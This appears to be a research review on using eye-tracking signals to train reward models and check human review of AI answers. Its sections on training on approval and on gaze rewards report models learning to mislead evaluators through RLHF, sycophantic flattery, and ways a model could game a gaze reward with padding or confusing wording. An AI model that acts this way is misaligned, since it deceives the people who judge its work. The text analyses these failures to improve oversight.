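The largest gain from spreading, 8.5 points, came on UltraFeedback. GPT-4, not people, rated the responses in this dataset, although Lee and colleagues describe their results as better prediction of human preferences. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 respond to each. GPT-4 scored every response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. Lee and colleagues used the highest- and lowest-rated responses as the preferred and rejected ones.

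GPT-4's judgments are a reasonable substitute for people's. Cui and colleagues asked three students to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs or call a tie. A quarter of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The students agreed with one another slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

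GPT-4's scores depend only on the text and on its own training. If predicted reading times help a reward model predict those scores, they must do so by summarising properties of the text that influence GPT-4. Cui and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be biased towards response length and certain styles, both of which predicted reading times could reflect.

### Why predicted gaze adds no information about the reader

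Suppose that 60% of readers prefer response A to response B. Predicted gaze is the same for all of them, so the best that a method using only the text can do, with or without predicted gaze, is to always choose A, which matches the preference of 60% of these readers.

Information theory makes the argument general. Let $J$ be the reader's judgement, $T$ the text and $\hat{G}$ the predicted gaze. The information that $T$ and $\hat{G}$ together contain about $J$ can be counted in two orders, starting with the text or with the gaze:

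$$I(J;T) + I(J;\hat{G} \mid T) = I(J;\hat{G}) + I(J;T \mid \hat{G})$$

The second term on the left is what predicted gaze adds for someone who already has the text. It is zero, because that person could run the predictor and get the same numbers. The last term on the right can't be negative, since extra information never makes an ideal guesser worse off. It follows that

$$I(J;\hat{G}) \le I(J;T)$$

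No calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else (the data-processing inequality). This limit applies however accurate the gaze predictor is.

The predictor does contain information that the text lacks, because it learned from recordings of 73 or 114 people. It learned, for example, that readers look longer at long and rare words. But this information is about reading in general, not about the person who judges the response. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who recorded people choosing between images, raise a similar objection to synthetic gaze in reward models, writing that such signals "do not capture actual human attention".

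### How it could still improve a reward model

The inequality describes a guesser with unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt it. But anyone trying to learn the sender's plans would much rather have the decrypted text, because decryption makes the information usable, even though it adds none in the usual sense.

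They define usable information relative to a set of permitted models, $\mathcal{V}$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the smallest average prediction penalty that any model in the set can achieve without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the smallest when the model sees $X$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, as in training a reward model.

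Suppose people like a response exactly when its tone matches the prompt's, both formal or both casual, and all four combinations are equally common. A simple model receives the two tones as inputs and can only weight and add them. No choice of weights gives a lower average penalty than predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the model also receives a third input that records whether the tones match, it can predict every judgement, and the usable information is 1 bit. The third input is a function of the other two, just as predicted gaze is a function of the text.

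A reward model with seven or eight billion parameters could presumably compute reading times itself, since the larger gaze predictor has only 125 million. But its training data is limited. Each preference pair records only one choice, and with about 6,000 pairs a large model can easily learn accidental patterns. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become less reliable as the permitted models become more complex and the examples fewer. Predicted gaze could act as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, by indicating which properties of the text to examine first.

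This reply could explain GazeReward's results without contradicting the data-processing inequality. But the improvement would then come from a convenient summary of the text and not from a reader's reaction to it, which was the most attractive part of the proposal. Other summaries, such as word length, might work as well.

If the explanation is right, the gain over a text-only model should shrink as training data grow. Training on different amounts of the same data would test this, but neither paper did so. Lee and colleagues reported a larger gain from spreading on UltraFeedback than on OASST1, although UltraFeedback has about eight times as many examples. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because both versions compared use gaze.

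### Controls that would identify the cause

GazeReward has more parameters than its baseline, gets some of its input from a second pretrained network, and, with GazeConcat, takes a longer input. A control keeps some of these differences and removes others.

| Control | What stays the same | What a result equal to GazeReward's would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled gaze: each response receives reading times predicted for another response | Extra parameters, longer input, typical values | The reading times need not belong to the text |
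| Random features: every word receives a fixed random number | Extra parameters, longer input, a consistent value for each word | The values need not resemble reading times |
| Word length and frequency in place of gaze | Two of the main causes of long reading times | A word list can replace the gaze predictor |
| Equal parameter counts: the baseline receives a projector of the same size, with a constant as input | Extra parameters | The added capacity is enough by itself |

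Neither paper reports any of them. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared each model that used gaze only with the same model without it. Lee and colleagues compared different ways of spreading reading times, all using the real predictions. Galliamov and colleagues retrained a GazeReward model on Mistral 7B for their own experiments but don't report its preference accuracy, so this doesn't serve as a replication.

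The parameter control is probably least important for GazeAdd, because the projector adds less than 0.01% to the parameters of a model this size. It is more relevant for GazeConcat, where the constant inputs should also take up as many positions as the gaze vectors. For the second predictor, a developer could also use a version of RoBERTa that was never trained on gaze. If its outputs helped as much, the benefit would come from using a second language model.

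The effect of response length should be tested separately. In OASST-ETC, which draws on the same collection as OASST1, the preferred response was longer in roughly 73% of pairs. If the same is true of the 416 test pairs, always picking the longer response would beat every version of GazeReward in the original paper. A reward model can learn length from the text alone, but GazeConcat also supplies it through the predicted gaze features.

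Some controls would probably perform well. In EyeMulator, which used simulated gaze to weight computer code, random weights produced about three quarters of the improvement in one test. The controls would also need more test data than the original comparison. Detecting a 2-point difference between real and shuffled gaze with 80% probability would require about 3,900 test pairs, assuming that the two models disagree on 20% of pairs. With 416 pairs, the smallest difference detectable with the same probability is about 6 points.

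### What shuffling revealed about gaze on images

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, ran a shuffled-gaze control in a different setting, using recorded gaze and images. They tracked people's eyes in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. A large model wrote a solution to each problem, linking each step to a place in the image. In some versions, it also received a list of where the person had looked. The researchers trained a smaller model on these solutions and tested it on new problems without gaze data.

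The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks and how well the smaller model's chosen locations predicted where people looked, in bits per fixation (0 means no better than a uniform guess).

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| One step for every fixation, from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| One step for every fixation, from the right trial | 55.9% | 1.04 |
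| Steps for a selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as optional guidance | 65.3% | 0.84 |

When the solutions had to include every fixation, real gaze produced no better answers than gaze from unrelated images, and both lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. With real gaze, the model learned to point where people look, but this did not help it answer correctly. Much of the loss probably comes from forcing the solution to follow a long list of locations, since gaze from unrelated images also lowered accuracy.

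Gaze worked best as optional guidance, where the model scored 1.1 points higher than one trained without gaze. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, both versions scored 68.8%, though the gaze-guided model still matched human gaze better (1.15 bits against 0.99). Sarch and colleagues shuffled gaze only for the version that used every fixation, so their best version, like GazeReward, has no shuffled-gaze control. Its 1.1-point lead could come from giving the large model any list of places to consider.

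## Where a gaze signal departs from truth

Even a perfect decoder of readers' judgements would reproduce their mistakes. How useful gaze is for checking facts therefore depends on how well people judge AI answers, and on whether their gaze is misleading in the same places where their verdicts are wrong.

### How well people judge AI answers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. The workers could search the web, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of trained fact-checkers. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts 80.6%. In a later round, after the workers had practiced, individuals reached 82.7%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%.

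Ordinary readers probably do worse, because the workers knew their job was to find errors and averaged more than two minutes per sentence. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, so these figures may not hold for newer models' errors.

People do even worse on harder material. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people on science, long documents, detecting deception and other subjects. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and majority votes 49.9%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, about 29% of the model's errors.

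Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Experience with an unreliable assistant doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants didn't learn the correct answers, a model with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 48% of the time, and one with a record of right advice 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each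 conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know rarely get such feedback.

Many people also rely on poor quality to spot errors, a cue that well-written errors lack. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of users who had encountered hallucinations described poor content quality as the main sign.

### How the errors compound

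Let $p$ be the probability that gaze matches the reader's judgement, and $q$ the probability that the judgement matches the truth. Gaze matches the truth when both steps succeed, and also when both fail, because the two errors then cancel out. If $p$ is 0.6, $q$ is 0.7 and the errors are independent, the probability is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$$

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first step scores $2p-1$ = 0.2 and the second $2q-1$ = 0.4. Their product is 0.08, which corresponds to 54% accuracy. If half the answers are true, this is only 4 points better than guessing. The result rises only to about 55% with the 61% that Chang and colleagues reached using gaze and mouse data and the 75% from Jain and colleagues, although one figure concerns preferences and the other facts.

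Independence is the doubtful assumption. In each row below, a reader judges 100 answers, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, and gaze matches the reader's judgement in 60 cases. The rows differ in how those 60 cases are split between correct and wrong judgements.

| Relation between the errors | Matches among 70 correct judgements | Matches among 30 wrong judgements | Gaze matches the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
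| Independent | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| Gaze follows wrong judgements more closely | 36 | 24 | 42 |
| Gaze follows wrong judgements less closely | 48 | 12 | 66 |

The last column adds the matches among correct judgements to the mismatches among wrong ones (42 + 12 in the first row). If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of error, the accuracy is roughly 0.54 + 0.45$\rho$, so a correlation of −0.09 is enough to reduce it to chance. Accuracy can range from 30% to 90%, so gaze could in principle be more accurate than the reader's own verdict.

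The second row could arise if ease of reading affects both gaze and verdict. A reader may read a false but fluent passage easily and believe it, or struggle with a true but difficult one and doubt it. In both cases gaze matches a wrong judgement. The third row requires gaze to reflect doubts that are missing from the verdict. Bohan and Staub and colleagues looked for such a reaction to errors that readers had missed and found little or none, which fits the first row better than the third.

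### Training on approval

These figures describe a fixed set of answers. Training changes the answers, and a model may learn to make the kinds of errors that people approve.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage. The students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

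| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become careless.

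In one task, arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, which presumably made them easier to follow. In the other, wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complex structure, so the students relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. A fixed rule that treats long looks as a sign of trouble might have flagged the programs but would probably have missed the arguments.

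Later work has weakened the result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the passage. The language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could not depend on it, so sounding convincing was the main thing left to learn.

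Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two settings. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses a well-known case of excessive agreement, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable.

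The original experiment was flawed because its reward model didn't have the passage. A reader who doesn't know the relevant fact is in the same position, so a model that learned from that reader's eye movements couldn't raise its score by being right.

### What a model would learn from a gaze reward

Study findings are mixed on whether a long look signals approval, so a developer might reward either smooth reading or long looks. These four invented answers show what each reward would favour.

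| Answer | Words | Average time per word | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 60 | 220 ms | 13.2 s |
| Fluent but false | 60 | 200 ms | 12.0 s |
| Hard but correct proof | 60 | 400 ms | 24.0 s |
| Correct but padded | 180 | 190 ms | 34.2 s |

A reward for smooth reading, measured by a short time per word, ranks the padded answer first, the fluent falsehood second and the proof last. A model trained this way would learn to use short, common words and make familiar claims. It would tend to drop technical terms, qualifications and any step of an argument that makes readers stop and think. It would also learn to avoid facts that contradict what readers believe, because surprise slows reading.

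This reward can penalise correct answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people took longer, asked more follow-up questions and were less confident when the AI system's answer was correct than when it was wrong. The paper suggests this happened because the correct answers went against their intuitions. Quick decisions can also be wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers with an AI explanation decided quickly, but relied too much on the explanation and made more mistakes.

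A reward for long gazes would favour a densely written proof over an easily read falsehood, as a developer would want, but it would favour an incorrect proof in equally dense notation just as much. If the reward is total reading time, padding would score higher than either proof. Rewarding time per word removes the incentive to pad, but the model can still raise its score by slowing readers down with rare words and confusing sentences, such as the garden-path sentence "When the cook stirred the soup boiled over."

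Combining the two rewards doesn't solve the problem. A developer who rewarded both easy reading and long reading time would get the padded answer, which has the shortest time per word and the longest total time.

Stronger selection widens the gap between the score and the truth. Suppose a gaze score has a correlation of 0.08 with correctness, the value implied by 54% accuracy, and both follow bell curves. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the gaze score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations but correctness by only 0.08 × 1.77, or 0.14, so almost all of the gain in score reflects something other than correctness. This estimate also assumes that the correlation survives training, and it may not if the model finds easier ways to raise the score than answering correctly.

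### Steering text with a gaze model

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, demonstrated one such way with real readers. They wanted to make texts easier or harder to read, for instance for language learners. They used a small Llama model to write short stories and a separate model to predict gaze duration (first-pass reading time). The gaze model was trained on the EMTeC recordings of people reading AI-generated texts.

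The language model was not retrained. At each step, the software scored the eight most probable continuations $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y) + w \sum_i \hat{g}_i$$

Here $P(y)$ is the language model's probability for the continuation, $\hat{g}_i$ is the predicted gaze duration for word $i$ in standardised units, and $w$ is the gaze weight. Suppose "runner-up" has a log probability of −1.0 and a gaze value of 0.8, while "second" has −1.6 and −0.3. "Runner-up" scores higher when $w$ = 0, but when $w$ = −2 it scores −2.6 and "second" scores higher, at −1.0.

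The researchers generated 18 stories, one from each of six prompts at steering weights of −2, 0 and +2. Twelve native and twelve non-native English speakers each read six of them in front of a laboratory eye tracker. The table shows the average gaze duration per word without steering, then how much it changed with steering.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90 ms | 130 ms |
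| Steering towards short times | −11 ms | −13 ms |
| Steering towards long times | +30 ms | +48 ms |
| Towards short times, allowing for word length and familiarity | −1 ms | 0 ms |
| Towards long times, allowing for word length and familiarity | 0 ms | +8 ms |

Steering therefore changed how people read almost entirely through word choice. Once the analysis accounted for each word's length and the share of native speakers who know it, only the 8-millisecond increase for non-native speakers remained statistically significant. Readers, especially non-native speakers, also rated stories as more difficult when the gaze weight was higher, but their interest ratings hardly changed.

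In the sample with a weight of −2, a story about a woman who never wins begins "For as long as she could remember, Emma had come in second place." At +2, she is "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up". At +5, which the researchers did not test on readers, the text breaks down into a long chain of hyphenated words.

The experiment shows that a system can substantially shift real readers' gaze in the desired direction by changing style alone. Slowing readers down was easier than speeding them up, which suggests that a reward for long looking would be easier to exploit than a reward for quick reading. The experiment couldn't test the effect on accuracy because the stories were fiction.

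### The same article with a different label

Text around an answer may also affect gaze. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tested this with labels disclosing AI use in news articles. They prepared AI-edited and largely AI-generated versions of six articles, each 250 to 300 words, and rotated them so that every article appeared with no label, a one-line label and a detailed label of about 60 words.

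Everyone first read four articles without labels. One group then read eight with one-line labels, and the other read eight with detailed labels. The results come from 30 people with usable gaze data.

| Average per article | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 53.5 s | 58.7 s | 49.5 s |
| Saccades | 208 | 222 | 187 |

Fixation time and saccades differed statistically significantly between the two labels, with a Cohen's d of 0.34 and 0.35 respectively. Pupil size and the readers' own ratings of mental effort barely differed. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label leaves readers wondering what role AI played, so they examine the article more closely.

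If that is right, a system that treated long looks as a sign of doubt would give the same article a lower score because of its label. But the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests, because the measurements include the time spent reading the label. At these readers' pace of about 190 milliseconds per word, a one-line label of 12 or 22 words takes two to four seconds to read, which could account for much of the 5.2-second increase over no label. Readers also always saw the unlabelled articles first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

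People with the detailed label spent less time even though they had more text to read, so the time needed to read the label can't explain the gap. Differences between the groups might explain it, since only about 15 people saw each kind of label and a few slow readers in one group could produce a gap of this size. The reported statistics closely match those from a test that treats the roughly 120 labelled readings in each group as independent, although each person contributed eight. Comparing each group with its own unlabelled readings would help separate the label's effect from the readers' speed, but the paper gives only one no-label average for both groups together.

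### Rereading as a pointer to passages worth checking

Gaze may still help reviewers decide where to look for errors, even if it can't identify them. A reviewer who checks a reread sentence against a source doesn't need to know why the reader went back to it, because the source shows whether the sentence is true.

*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) gives an example log from an assistant that tracks its user's eyes. The user was reading about Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics. The log lists six looks at the heading and opening sentence, frequent returns to the word "theorem", and a return to the introduction after about 47 seconds. These entries show a few places that slowed the reader down, but not whether the text is wrong.

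People's behaviour may also reveal doubts that don't appear in their final verdict. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers recorded mouse and keyboard activity, not gaze. In one pattern, people paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then accepted the chatbot's false answer, so their final answers showed no sign of doubt.

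This is the best available hint that errors in behaviour and verdict could be correlated in the helpful direction, as in the third row of the earlier table. But the pattern involved only nine people in one task, and Liu and colleagues found it by searching 154 clusters of behaviour. They also found that people who scrolled through the task material at the start, apparently reading it carefully, tended to accept fewer errors. Their slow reading may have reflected care rather than a problem in the text.

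Bohan's forewarned students looked back in 34% of passages with an error and 26% of those without. If the same rates applied to each sentence of a 20-sentence answer with two false sentences, rereading would flag an average of 0.7 false sentences and 4.7 true ones. About 13% of the flagged sentences would be false, compared with 10% of sentences picked at random. If the reader noticed every error, the look-back rates would be 42% and 21%, and 18% of the flagged sentences would be false.

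The check that follows a flag also needs careful design. Jain and colleagues found that, on the sentences their AI fact-checker was least certain about, showing people search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong. Once people had more practice, even the quotations no longer helped. At the 34% rate, a single reader would also pass over about two thirds of the false sentences without looking back, so those sentences would not be flagged for a check.

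## How many readers would be needed, and what gaze could check instead

One person's gaze reveals little about a response, but a company with millions of users could get a stronger signal by averaging the gaze of everyone who reads the same text. Whether this would help depends on where the noise in the measurements comes from.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that $n$ people read the same two responses, and a program measures how much longer each person spends per word on the worse one. For reader $i$, the difference is

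$$x_i = \mu + t + r_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference over all pairs and readers. The term $t$ depends on the pair but is the same for every reader. It is negative, for example, if the better response contains more rare words. The term $r_i$ covers everything specific to one reading, such as the person's habits and the tracker's error. The variances of $t$ and $r_i$ are $\sigma_{\text{text}}^2$ and $\sigma_{\text{reader}}^2$.

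The program averages the $n$ differences and picks the response that people read faster. Averaging divides the variance of $r_i$ by $n$ but leaves $t$ as it was. If both follow bell curves, the program picks the better response with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reader}}^2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table uses $\mu$ = 0.2, about the effect size in OASST-ETC, and a total variance of 1.

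| Readers | All noise from readers | Half the variance from texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 41 | 90% | 61% |
| 100 | 98% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 61% |

If all the noise comes from readers, 90% accuracy requires $0.2\sqrt{n} = 1.28$, or about 41 readers. If half the variance comes from the texts, accuracy can't exceed $\Phi(0.2/\sqrt{0.5})$, or about 61%, however many readers there are. In the other 39% of pairs, $t$ is negative and larger in magnitude than $\mu$, so adding readers makes the program more likely to give the wrong answer.

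The three preference datasets don't show the true split, but the text variance can't be zero because word length and frequency affect nearly all readers in the same direction. A developer could reduce this variance by subtracting the reading time that these properties predict, but that would also shrink $\mu$ if part of the original difference came from them.

Errors that all readers miss behave like $t$. If no reader knows when the Suez Canal opened, the average reaction to a false date approaches the average reaction to the true one as readers are added. If most readers believe the false date, it will look more correct than the true one on average. Spoken or written verdicts have the same problem. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. If people's errors had been independent, a majority vote among just three people would have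 been right about 84% of the time.

### The price of one explicit rating

Säuberli and colleagues paid their eye-tracking participants 10 euros for a session of 30 to 45 minutes, or about 13 to 20 euros an hour. Reading a pair of short responses like those in GREAT takes about 40 seconds, so each reading would cost 15 to 22 cents at that rate. Forty-one readings would cost 6 to 9 euros, not counting equipment and calibration.

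Asking one of those readers which response was better would add only a few seconds. In GREAT, such answers agreed with other people's labels 80% of the time. Reaching 80% with gaze would take about 18 readers if all the noise came from readers, and would be impossible if half of it came from the texts.

Explicit ratings are a weaker signal where people disagree more. In OASST-ETC, participants' choices matched the original labels in only 58% of trials, no more often than a rule that picks the response with the shorter reading time per word. But a developer who has already paid someone to read both responses has little reason not to ask which one they prefer.

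The case for using gaze is stronger when people would read the text anyway and don't have to be paid. But most AI answers have only one reader, so gaze can't be averaged across readers. Search engines may be an exception, because they can show the same AI-written summary to many people.

### Text that nobody looks at

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people doing ten search tasks each on copies of Google results pages. The pages had an AI summary above ten ordinary results.

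| Average | AI summary | Ten ordinary results together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time per page | 27.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Fixation time divided by word count | 170 ms | 34 ms |

People normally spend about 200 milliseconds per word when they read a passage in full. At that pace, the participants had time to read about 85% of the summary once, but only 17% of the ordinary results. The per-word figures come from totals for whole regions of the page, so they don't show which sentences people skipped.

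Attention also declined towards the bottom of the page. Participants spent 100 milliseconds per word on the first ordinary result and 36 on the seventh, and only 25 participants looked at the tenth. They spent four times as long on the part of the page visible without scrolling as on the rest, although it made up only 44% of the page. Fixations averaged 232 milliseconds in both parts, so a system that recorded only average fixation duration would miss the difference.

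Low coverage means more visitors are needed. If each visitor read a random 17% of the ordinary results, collecting 41 readings of a given sentence would take about 240 visits, compared with 48 for a sentence in the summary. Real visitors don't skip at random, so text near the bottom would need many more visits. Long chatbot answers have the same problem, since some workers in IFLLM barely read certain responses.

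Allawati and colleagues also compared each participant's ten searches and found that longer fixation time went with slightly lower ratings of relevance. The correlation was −0.11 for the summary and −0.33 for the ordinary results.

A false sentence that nobody reads produces no regressions, just like a true sentence that everybody reads smoothly. To tell the two apart, a system has to record which text people looked at. That record could also be used on its own to check whether the person who approves the text has looked at it.

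### Whether a reviewer read the passage

If an employee approves an AI-written report, but a working eye tracker recorded that their gaze never came near page four, the approval is no evidence about that page. We can conclude this without knowing whether long looks signal interest or doubt. But a record of the employee looking at page four wouldn't show that they had checked it, because people can look at an error without noticing it, as Bohan's readers did about half the time.

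*GAZEAIDE* (2026) describes a tool that applies this idea to code. It can tint or fade code that a programmer has already looked at. A guided review turns the viewed regions into a list of steps, where the programmer adds notes and marks what they have reviewed. Keeping that mark separate from the gaze record is sensible, since a programmer can look at code without reviewing it. The paper presents these features as possible applications and doesn't claim that they improve reviews.

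The detail in a gaze record depends on the tracker, and a webcam might show only which section a reviewer looked at. Software that logs scrolling and time on the page provides some of the same evidence without a camera, so gaze tracking should have to outperform it. Reviewers who know their gaze is being checked can defeat the check by moving their eyes down the page without reading.

A classifier might catch some of this, since gaze can distinguish skimming from careful reading. But *Beyond Instructed Tasks* (2025) found significant differences between the gaze of students reading naturally in a classroom and that of students following instructions. A classifier trained on people who were told to skim may therefore miss someone who skims out of boredom.

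### What happens when programmers review AI-written code

Code review is a good test of these ideas because researchers can plant errors and count how many people find.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects with faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They told half the participants where the code came from.

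| Average | Told | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s |
| Average fixation | 493 ms | 438 ms |

The informed group looked longer and fixed more bugs, but this doesn't mean that gaze can identify the better reviewers. The paper relates success to one gaze measure, the ratio of time spent on code to time spent on comments. The ratio's correlation with fixing bugs was 0.10, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The ratio was higher in the informed group, which suggests that they focused less on the comments relative to the code. Tang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that informed programmers focused more on the comments, which contained the instructions given to Copilot.

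*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code itself. Thirty-two software professionals reviewed four Python files, all written by people before AI assistants became common. For some sections, some participants saw a false label saying that an AI tool had generated the code, while others saw the same code without the label.

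The label made people look longer, especially at complex code. For one 25-line section, it added 15 seconds of fixation time, a 60% increase. But the length of saccades, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Fourteen also used the prompt printed in the label, either to check the code against it or to understand what the code was for, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the two.

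Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the extra time may or may not have improved the reviews. A company that gave more weight to approvals with longer fixation times would favour reviews of labelled code without knowing whether those reviews had caught more faults.

An earlier study, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), found the opposite pattern, with programmers looking less at code when working with Copilot than when working with a human partner. But those programmers were writing code with help, whereas Khojah's participants were asked only to review it. How long people look at AI-written code therefore depends on the task as well as on how carefully they check the code.

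The most accurate prediction of review quality comes from a system with several sensors. *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* (Hijazi, Durães and colleagues, 2022) reports 87.8% accuracy. The system counts a section of code as badly reviewed if the reviewer did not find all its bugs (Madeira, *iReview*, 2022). Its inputs include reading time and the number of return visits, but also heart rate, the reviewer's experience and the complexity of the code. An employer already knows the last two, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how much the eye tracker contributes.

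### Detecting lapses of attention

A reviewer may look at every line while thinking about something else. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, cite an estimate that learners' minds wander about 30% of the time. They tested a range of classifiers on five gaze datasets, always on people who were not in the training data.

The table shows the classifier with the best F1 score, which combines the share of lapses caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures and is approximate.

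| Setting and task | Area under the ROC curve | Lapses flagged | Attentive moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, mathematics videos | 0.68 | 72% | 42% |
| Laboratory, recorded lecture | 0.62 | 67% | 51% |
| Home, reading or listening to a story | 0.62 | 83% | 60% |
| Home, reading | 0.51 | 90% | 88% |
| Home, educational video | 0.48 | 81% | 86% |

The home reading result contradicts Bodonhelyi and colleagues' conclusion that the best classifiers perform well on both videos and reading. The classifier there caught 90% of lapses only because it flagged nearly everything, which can produce a respectable F1 score. All five results are uncertain because each test used only about a tenth of the participants, between four and eleven people.

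The labels are also imperfect, because mind wandering has no objective marker and researchers rely on people to report their own lapses. Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite studies in which readers reread after up to 45% of lapses and retraced about nine seconds of text. Some regressions therefore come from lapses in attention rather than problems in the text, which further weakens rereading as a sign of error.

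### How much weight a rating deserves

Even a weak attention detector could help a developer decide how much to trust each rating. Suppose reviewers lose attention on 30% of passages and guess on those, but judge 80% of the rest correctly. Their overall accuracy would be 71%.

In 1,000 passages with 300 lapses, the best laboratory detector in the table would flag 217 of the lapses and 295 of the 700 passages that reviewers read attentively. Only 42% of its warnings would be correct. Ratings would be 75% accurate for passages without a warning and 67% accurate for passages with one.

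If errors are independent, the best way to combine ratings is to weight each one by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability of being correct. The weight is 1.09 for a rating without a warning and 0.72 for one with a warning, so the rating without a warning should count about one and a half times as much. A rating of a passage the reviewer never looked at has $p$ = 0.5 and a weight of zero.

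This modest gain assumes laboratory equipment. With the detector for home reading, a warning would hardly change the weight. Mistakes do less harm with this method than when gaze is used to judge the text, since a false warning leads only to a second reading or a slightly lower weight.

### What gaze data reveals about a person

The same recordings can reveal much that an employer or chatbot company has no need to know. According to *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021), eye-tracking data may disclose identity, age, gender, ethnicity, personality, intoxication, emotional state, and physical and mental health. Some of these inferences need little data. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) describes earlier work that used 20 seconds of gaze per person, with acceptable results for extraversion and conscientiousness and weaker results for other traits.

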